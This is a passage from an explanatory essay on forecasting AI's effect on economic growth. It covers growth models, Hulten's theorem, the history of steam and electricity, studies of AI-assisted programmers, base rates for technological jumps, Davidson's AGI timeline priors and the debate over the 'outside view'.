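The equations may also mislead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that diminishing returns alone can never stop progress in semi-endogenous models, but only because of the models' mathematical form. In these models, progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research, then speeds up as AI takes over, and finally becomes exponential again at a much faster rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard models measure research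 in a single unit of efficiency, so they don't distinguish an AI that does familiar tasks more efficiently from one that can do new tasks, although only the second removes work that people still have to do.

Growiec and Prettner also expect the growth rate to level off. In their account, output growth rises towards the growth rate of computing hardware, historically 20–30% a year, if machines can substitute for people well enough and energy doesn't run short. That would be an enormous change, though growth might stay just below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

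All these models lack the same evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two things economists still need to measure: whether the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds once the wider economy is part of the loop, and the returns to research when growth is not steady. Bloom's estimate of 0.32 comes from decades of steady growth with human researchers, and nobody knows whether it would hold if research effort doubled every year.

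### What would count against each theory

Supporters of these theories can explain away almost any failed prediction. If growth stops accelerating, they can point to falling birth rates, and if AI arrives and growth stays at 3%, they can point to some task that only people can do. A theory deserves weight in a forecast only if its supporters say beforehand what would prove it wrong.

Kremer's theory does fairly well by this standard. It would have counted against the theory if larger isolated societies had not advanced faster, or if better technology or land had made ancient peoples permanently richer instead of more numerous. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) examines the second possibility by comparing countries with different land. Kremer also shows how a rival theory fails. If technology speeds up its own growth regardless of population, strongly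 enough to explain the ancient acceleration, then its growth rate should have risen about eightfold when technology doubled after the Second World War, but no such rise occurred.

The returns to research are a bigger problem for him. If land earned a third of income in farming economies and returns were as low as 0.32, population growth would not have accelerated. Kremer's figures imply returns of about 2, but he compares technology with total population, while Bloom counts research effort, which has grown faster. Either ideas were easier to find in the past, or land mattered less than Kremer assumes, or the ancient acceleration did not happen. Better estimates of returns to research before 1900 would help to decide between these explanations. They would also test Davidson's view that falling birth rates rather than scarcer ideas ended the acceleration. At present he supports that view mainly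 with growth models, which are weak evidence when a growth model is what is being tested.

Semi-endogenous theory makes a riskier prediction, that productivity growth will slow if the world's research effort stops growing. If productivity instead kept rising at its old rate for several decades, the theory would be wrong. To test this, its supporters would have to count researchers in every country and say in advance how long new ideas take to affect output. AI may spoil the test by adding to research effort just as the number of human researchers levels off.

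If AI labour is going to bring explosive growth, signs of it should appear in other figures before they appear in total output. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven such signs, including a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. In US data up to about 2014, five pointed away from explosive growth, and the other two were changing so slowly that they suggested it would not begin until about 2100. These results made Davidson more doubtful about explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed his view of later decades. The data predate nearly all the AI systems now in use, so someone should repeat the tests.

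Suppose AI workers become cheaper than people in most jobs, including research and construction, and their number doubles every few years. If output still grows by only 3% a year after a decade or two, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Its supporters could reply that a few tasks that still need humans are limiting growth. If so, spending should shift heavily towards those tasks, as it shifted away from food when farming became more productive. Slow growth without that shift would count against both the theory's prediction and its supporters' explanation.

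## How gains in one technology add up to growth in the whole economy

A machine can transform the industry that uses it while hardly changing national growth. Halving the cost of power saves a mill owner a lot of money, but the effect on the whole economy depends on power's share of total spending. A forecaster who starts from detailed evidence about AI therefore has to weight each cost saving by the share of total spending it applies to.

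### Hulten's theorem

The standard rule for doing so comes from the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year, of which $20 billion goes on software. If programmers learn to make the same software for 10% less, they free $2 billion of labour and equipment for other uses, and total output rises by about 0.2%:

gain in total output ≈ share of the economy × saving

By Hulten's theorem, this holds for small changes in an efficient economy, however tangled the links between its industries. For an industry that sells to other firms, the share is its sales divided by total output. (These shares add up to more than 100%, because steel counts once when the steelmaker sells it and again as part of the car.)

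Economic historians use similar arithmetic, called growth accounting, to study the past. They add up a technology's contributions from cheaper production and from the extra machines firms bought, weighting each by its share of the economy.

### Steam, electricity and computers

Steam is the usual example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Its early contribution to British growth was tiny. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003) reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam only caught up with water power in 1830. By then Britain's steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower and made up about 1.5% of its capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used practically none. Crafts elsewhere cites an estimate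 that British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

Early steam engines burned too much coal to compete with water power in most places. Their efficiency improved more slowly than Allen suggests, since Crafts dates engines that burned only 2 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour to the early twentieth century, not the mid-nineteenth.

The later gains were also modest. Between 1870 and 1910 the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had 9.66 million horsepower by the end, so the saving came to:

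£3.9 × 9.66 million ≈ £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP

Halving the cost of power over forty years added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth, which was too little to notice in national output.

Railways added more to growth. By 1855 they had absorbed capital worth 30% of a year's GDP, and the combined effect of railways and stationary engines peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years, but the published version of his paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), places the peak about a hundred years after Watt.

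Electricity took about 40 years from the first commercial power stations to its main effect on American growth, a delay that the economic historian Paul David made famous by comparing the dynamo with the computer. The gains then came abruptly. Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, reports that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in US manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the 1920s.

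Factories had to change before electricity could add much to productivity. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor saved a little on power but kept the same awkward building. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines to suit the work and build cheaper factories. But few owners would tear down a sound building to get that gain. David and Gavin Wright estimated that individual motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this added about 0.7 points to growth for the whole country. Electricity's other effects added only about 0.3 points.

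Economists call this kind of spending complementary investment, and it can make a good technology look useless for years. Suppose a firm spends 3% of its staff time on reorganizing for five years and then produces 20% more with the same staff. Its measured productivity is lower during those five years, even though the project is going to plan. National statistics would show the dip but not the reorganization, which a case study of the firm would pick up.

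Computers seemed to follow the same pattern. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts found this a bit unfair, because computers, software and telecoms equipment added about 0.7 percentage points a year to US growth between 1974 and the mid-1990s, and over twice that in the late 1990s. Even the earlier figure was more than steam ever added in Britain. He thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected a larger effect so soon.

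His comparison somewhat overstates computers' contribution relative to that of engines, because US statisticians count a faster computer as more computer and nobody made the same allowance for engines. This difference in method accounts for a little under 0.2 points. A more basic limit is that growth accounting measures what a technology contributed, not how much slower growth would have been without it. Without steam, for example, mill owners would have built more waterwheels.

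### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied Hulten's theorem to the next ten years of AI in the United States. The calculation is short:

1. Tasks that AI could affect make up about 20% of the economy's work.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI in about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6%.
3. In those tasks AI saves about 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of all costs.
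4. Productivity therefore rises by 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over the decade.

He then lowers the figure to about 0.53%, because the early experiments mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn. Spread over ten years, either figure is well under 0.1 percentage points a year.

The method is sound for changes of this size, but the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. If each of the three percentages doubles, the gain rises eightfold, to 5.3%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times his figure. The 27% saving comes from experiments with early chatbots, done well before agents could write whole programs. Forecasters should redo the calculation with current figures instead of quoting Acemoglu's result.

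The estimate also includes only savings on work that people already do. A similar estimate for steam power made in 1800 would have included pumping and spinning but left out railways.

### Where the rule fails

Electricity production and Walmart each account for roughly 3% of US GDP, according to EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*. Hulten's theorem therefore implies that a 1% loss of productivity in either would do equal damage to the economy. That may be true of a loss that small, but a 50% loss would clearly do more damage in electricity production, because shoppers can go to another store, while factories can't run without power.

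The rule fails for large changes because they also change the shares. As electricity becomes scarce, people spend a larger share of their income on it, so each further loss reduces output more. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) found that allowing for this almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

Large improvements work the other way round, at least for things that are hard to replace. As software becomes abundant, its share of spending falls and further improvement matters less. How far the share moves depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how readily the economy uses more of one thing in place of another. With *s* for software's share and *A* for the factor by which its productivity rises, and with the same workers and machines in each industry as before:

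new output ÷ old output = [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *A*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

The table applies this formula to software at 2% of the economy.

| Software productivity multiplied by | Gain in output if *σ* = 0.5 | If *σ* = 1 (constant share) | If *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.18% | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 15% | 160% |

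The three columns are nearly the same for a 10% improvement, so Hulten's theorem is enough in that case, but they differ by a factor of about 80 for a thousandfold improvement. Most of the dispute over AI and growth is about which column applies.

### Weak links

Most growth economists would choose the left-hand column. They often explain this choice with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, though nearly everything else on board worked. When production needs many steps and none can replace another, the worst step, which economists call the weak link, limits the result.

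Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the whole economy on this idea. They set *σ* at 0.3, partly because most estimates of how well machines substitute for labour are below 1. They also cite the history of computers. Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, observes that each of us has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the share of US business income going to the owners of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen.

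Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if *σ* is 0.5 and by less if *σ* is 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only 18%.

The 18% figure leaves everything else unchanged, so it assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work, who make up half the labour force measured by pay, contribute nothing afterwards. If they all took up the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, and more once firms had bought the extra equipment. Retraining half the workforce would take a long time, so 18% may be a fair guess for the early years, but it is too low as a long-run estimate.

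Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past growth. They estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, later US productivity growth would have been 87% lower. On this account, growth came mainly from moving more tasks to machines, because the other tasks soon limit the gains from improving a machine at a task it already does. The 87% figure is fragile because they measured how fast automation spread by asking ChatGPT, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between the yearly improvement of machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

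Their forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If automation continues at the pace of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth accelerates, reaching 7.3% a year by about 2030 and 13% by about 2040 in Jones's updated figures in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Income eventually becomes infinite if machines can do every task. If people must always do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold, and growth then drops to the rate at which people themselves improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

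In the slower scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks permanently require humans. During that time, no one could tell from growth figures alone whether an explosion was coming. Studying which tasks still couldn't be automated might give a hint.

Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Weak links limit growth only until machines can do those tasks too, so the main question is how long the last few tasks will still need people, which forecasters can't infer from a value of *σ* estimated from past decades.

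### A small sector that keeps its value

Now take a sector whose share of the economy grows. Suppose it makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while the other 99% grows by 3%. Total growth is each part's growth weighted by its share, so at the start it is:

1% × 100% + 99% × 3% ≈ 4.0%

The table follows the same economy before and after that point.

| Year | Sector's share of output | Total growth over the next year |
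|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.04% | 3.0% |
| −3 | 0.14% | 3.1% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 22% | 24% |
| 7 | 51% | 53% |

The sector has been doubling all along, but until about year 0 its effect on the economy is smaller than the ordinary swings of the business cycle. Five years later the economy is growing by 24% a year. Tracking the sector would have given forecasters at least five years' notice of this acceleration, which they would have missed by extrapolating from the economy as a whole.

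The example assumes that the sector's output keeps its value as it multiplies, but the price of computing power fell so fast that people could buy vastly more of it while spending a smaller share of their income on it. If the price of the imaginary sector's output fell just fast enough to hold its share at 1%, the sector would add one point to growth every year and total growth would stay at 4.0%. A forecaster should therefore watch the sector's share of spending as well as its physical output. If that share is flat or falling, rapid growth in chips, lines of code or AI-written text is weak evidence that total output will surge.

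### Programmers

Programming is the best current test of these ideas, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues check before accepting.

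The company reached that point in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI's share of the doubling is less certain. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI, most of which came as people gained experience with the tools. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither of them significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use, which seems plausible.

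Checking the work became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that measure would miss slow damage to code quality. The company placed no limits on AI spending, and the gains were concentrated in its newer programs. He and colleagues treat their result as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

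Developers can submit more pull requests (proposed code changes) without producing more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier and measured output at every stage.

| Stage of work | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple |
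|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The two studies roughly agree on pull requests, where they overlap. After that the gain shrinks quickly: commits rise 180%, but releases rise 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps in the first three months after launch.

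Under Hulten's theorem, if software is 2% of GDP, a 30% gain in finished products adds about 0.6% to output. Using the 180% task-level gain instead gives 3.6%, though both figures describe the same developers with the same tools. Neither is a proper forecast, since extra output isn't quite the same as a cost saving, but mistaking the task-level result for a gain in finished products makes the estimate six times as large.

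The study misses most software that companies write for internal use, where much of the value may be. The attenuation can also change. Autocomplete tools raised releases by 10%, and the interactive agents that followed raised them by another 20%.

### Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve every month, but a hospital can adopt them only as fast as it can find out where they fail, retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

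The cases above give them a good deal of support. Jones adds that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job. Self-driving cars first completed a long desert race in 2005, and their development since then has taken more than 20 years.

The main reply is that earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work and left people to do everything else, including reorganizing around the machine. People had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, for example. AI that substitutes for labour in general could redesign the workflow, write the new procedures and check the results, so it would supply much of its own complementary investment. It could also restore the increasing returns that growth theorists associate with a growing workforce. If this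 reply is right, the 40 years that electricity took are weak evidence of how long AI will take.

The software company's experience partly supports this reply. When human reviewers could not keep up, the company passed much of the reviewing to AI within months, without waiting for a new generation of buildings or managers. But software is close to the ideal case for fast adoption, because the work is digital, mistakes are usually reversible and programmers like new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for hospitals and construction sites than for programming. Even there, forecasters have no standard historical delay to use. The lag was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and by the 1980s computers were already adding more to growth than steam ever had.

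Growth figures for the next few years will not show which view is right, because both are compatible with roughly normal growth at first. Records from inside firms could show this sooner. If people are still checking most of AI's work five years from now, and spending keeps shifting towards tasks that only people can do, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right. If AI takes over each new bottleneck soon after it appears, as it partly did with code review, total growth could look normal until shortly before it takes off.

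## Turning many episodes into a base rate

Two cases, such as steam and electricity, are too few to show how long a new technology usually takes to affect growth. Forecasters can instead collect many comparable episodes (a reference class) and count how often a given outcome occurred (the base rate). This is a middle course between fitting one curve and studying one case, and it works only if the episodes really are comparable and nobody picked them because of how they turned out.

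### Counting sudden jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, counts sudden jumps in technological progress to help estimate how likely AI is to make one. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about ninety suggested examples by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then looked for data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

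AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend, rather than just departing from a line drawn through patchy data.

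The 38 trends contained 88 jumps. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
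| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
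| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |

The study included two AI trends: chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image-recognition contest. Neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though the image data covered only the two years before the system being assessed.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve one assumes for earlier progress. In the thousand years before 1945, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of about 11 more doublings. On these round numbers, that is 5,600 years of progress. But if explosives had improved by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, the same jump would equal three million years of progress.

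The *Great Eastern* shows the opposite effect. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the size of Royal Navy warships followed something close to a hyperbola, which pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Grace has the impression that not much happened when the date arrived. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for forty years. Extrapolating world output along a hyperbola could fail in the same way.

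Some of the jumps were predictable from more detailed data. Aircraft got faster from 1903 onwards, but none could fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic until 1919, by which time they were about four times as fast as the best liners. A ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any aircraft in the record. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds separately could have predicted this. Similarly, years of steady improvement in AI could take effect all at once in jobs where employers can't use it until it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

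Other jumps happened because somebody decided to pay for them. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, but it was inaccurate, and the Germans built it mainly to frighten Parisians. Trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. Economic growth depends more on cost and usefulness than on record sizes, so the overall count probably exaggerates the frequency of jumps that matter for growth.

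### Correcting for the search

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large and robust jump. But AI Impacts was looking for jumps, and treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common they are. The ten events also overlap, since four of them are ways of getting something across the Atlantic quickly.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to remove the bias by starting from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors weren't thinking about jumps. Of the 50, 19 seemed to have had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had a jump that looked big. If closer study would confirm a third of those, about four technologies (8%) had a large, robust jump.

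The assumption of a third looks about right. In a comment on the essay, one of the AI Impacts researchers noted that the group had already investigated eight of the 50 and found large, robust jumps in three. The researcher also explained that the original 32% was so high because people had only suggested candidates that looked abrupt, and the group had then dropped the unpromising ones before collecting data. The 32% is therefore the share of strong candidates that passed the final checks.

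The Wikipedia list is also biased, though less so, because histories of technology omit technologies that never amounted to much. In addition, one person judged all 50, mostly from Wikipedia articles. Still, 8% is a much better starting point than 32% if one knows nothing else about a technology.

For AI, the essay raises the estimate to about 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 may have been a jump. It describes this adjustment as unprincipled, and other commenters replied that GPT-3 had followed a predicted trend. The adjustment more than tripled the estimate. That may be reasonable, but the 30% then depends more on a judgment about one case than on the 50 technologies.

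### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A count of jumps does not tell us when AI will be able to do most human work. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort the field has put in and that it has not yet built AGI.

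The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success:

chance of success next year = 1 / (*N* + *n*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first year of research, and *n* is the number of years of failure so far. A classic rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace sets *N* at 2. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success is then 1/66 in the next year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson rejects Laplace's rule because it implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten.

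He instead chooses *N* by looking at four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
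| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative, but the best data |

The estimate for scientific fields draws on 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list omits fields that failed, so Davidson prefers the cautious figure. The class of technologies under development in 2020 serves as a check. One commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading or greatly extending human lifespans. If it gave all such projects a high chance of success, it would predict far more revolutions than actually occur.

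Davidson settles on a starting yearly chance of 1/300. By 2020 that chance has fallen to 1/364, and the chance of 16 more years of failure is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 years of failure make little difference, because someone who thought the project might take centuries should not be surprised that it took more than 64 years. The starting chance matters much more. Starting at 1/50 gives 12%, and starting at 1/1,000 gives 1.5%.

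Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for US research effort over the long run. When Davidson counts each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8%. When he counts increases in the computing power behind the largest AI system, it rises to 15%. He averages the three measures and gives 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, setting the weights by intuition. His final estimate is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

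A critic in the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because there is no clear first trial, let alone one whose chance of success bears on all the later ones. The reply was that the estimate depends mostly on the reference classes. That is correct, but it means the estimate can be no better than those classes, and Davidson himself calls all four arguments fairly weak.

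### How the 2021 estimates look now

The method now gives lower figures than it did in 2021. The calendar-year version falls from 4.2% to 2.6% when updated to the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI and with ten years left. Davidson calculated in advance that his overall estimate for 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. It will keep dropping each year until AGI arrives, however capable AI becomes, because he deliberately excluded all evidence about what AI systems can do.

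Davidson's estimates of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 look far too low next to the forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collected, which range from 2027 to 2047. Faster spending on AI explains only part of the gap. In Davidson's central case, the largest training run costs $1 billion by 2036. In the version based on computing power, raising that cost from $100 million to $100 billion increases the 2036 estimate only from 11% to 20%.

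Most of the gap comes from the evidence he left out. To raise the probability from 4.6% to 50%, that evidence would have to be about 21 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Programmers now use AI to write much of their code and review some of it, which is much easier to explain if AGI is years away than if it is centuries away. So a ratio of 21 is not outlandish, though nobody can calculate it exactly. The 2021 figures are still a fair summary of what the history of research projects alone implies, but they are a poor forecast for anyone who also has evidence from recent AI systems.

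### Rival reference classes

Every episode belongs to many classes, and the base rate depends on which class the forecaster picks. The table shows three ways to classify AI, using the history of technology and Hanson's growth modes.

| AI as another... | Past cases | Effect on growth | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tool | Thousands of programs | None visible in national figures | Growth stays near its present rate |
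| General-purpose technology | Steam, electricity, computers | From a few hundredths of a percentage point a year to about 1.5 points | A modest rise, perhaps after decades |
| Change of growth mode | Farming, industry | Growth became roughly 60 to 270 times as fast | The economy doubles in anything from weeks to four years |

All three descriptions of AI are accurate or at least defensible, so the facts about AI don't settle which class to use. Past cases can also fall into more than one class. Steam, for example, is both a general-purpose technology and part of industrialization, the largest acceleration on record.

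None of the three general-purpose technologies made the world economy grow by 30% a year, but Laplace's rule would still give the next one a 1 in 5 chance of doing so, because there are only three cases. The growth-mode class contains only technologies that did transform growth, so it can suggest how large the next transformation might be, but it can't show whether AI will cause one.

Past cases might show how often transformative changes happen. Two in 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which implies a chance of about 1.2% between now and 2100. But technology now advances much faster than it did in the Stone Age. Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. The same two events then imply a chance of about 1 in 130 a year, or 43% over the same period. The estimates differ only because the first counts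 opportunities in years and the second counts them in technological progress.

Karnofsky runs into an extreme version of this problem when he asks how likely this century is to be the most important in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the chance for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. But he thinks humanity may well spread across the galaxy within the next thousand centuries, in which case each of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. A forecaster can get almost any starting probability by changing which centuries to count.

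Davidson's reviewers suggested more classes. AGI might resemble ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, or inventions that people imagined long before they could build them, such as flying machines. A forecaster can average across classes, but the result depends on the weights. Suppose someone gives 50% weight to software tools, 40% to general-purpose technologies and 10% to growth modes, and expects explosive growth only under growth modes. The forecast is then a 10% chance of explosive growth, which is simply the weight on growth modes.

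The best grounds for choosing those weights are causal. Farming and industry changed the growth rate because they removed a limit on the whole economy, while most software speeds up one kind of work and leaves the other limits in place. The growth-mode class deserves a large weight if AI can replace labour in general, including research, but AI is closer to electricity if a few essential tasks will always need people. Forecasters therefore can't use reference classes in place of a causal argument, because they need such an argument to choose between the classes.

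### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters often defend a base rate by calling it the outside view, a term that in Kahneman and Tversky's work meant predicting from the statistics of similar cases. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people now use the term for almost anything. His list includes:

- extrapolating a trend;
- deferring to experts or to conventional wisdom;
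- averaging several methods by intuition;
- shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias;
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction.

People use the opposite label, "inside view", just as loosely, and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both of his lists. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

Kokotajlo's main complaint is that calling a method "the outside view" gives it credibility that a different method earned. Psychologists have evidence that predicting from many similar cases corrects common errors. That evidence doesn't show that extrapolating world output works, or that a forecaster should trust a feeling that something is too weird. Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which can rest on a single case and a loose resemblance. "AI is like electricity" is an analogy, and calling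 it the outside view doesn't make it a base rate. He wants people to name the method they are using, but he doesn't object to any of the methods where they are appropriate, and he cites Davidson's four classes as an example of proper use.

One reply is that most items on the list are still forms of statistical reasoning, which research on forecasting gives broad grounds for preferring to long chains of deduction. A defender of this view used earlier descriptions of AI to question a recent argument about when human-level AI would arrive. Some people had argued that AI had recently reached the intelligence of an insect, at about the time computers matched an insect's brain in power, and that human-level AI would therefore follow once computers matched the human brain. But Hans Moravec had described AI as insect-like around 1990, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that computers had achieved roughly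 insect-level intelligence in the 1970s. The new claim deserved suspicion because experts had evidently found the resemblance easy to see for decades.

The reply to that example was that the earlier remarks were casual and newer work had begun to compare AI with insects more carefully. The defender agreed that a rigorous comparison would make the old cases less relevant. A loose reference class can therefore be a good reason to check a claim, but the result of a good check should then count for more than the class.

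Another reviewer of the essay kept both terms for a different reason. The reviewer used "outside" for methods used to find patterns and "inside" for methods used to find mechanisms, with neither label implying that a method is reliable. The reviewer also agreed with Kokotajlo that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view had made the argument sound stronger than it was. This position seems right, since the shared label describes a real feature of the methods.

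### Tests for a reference class

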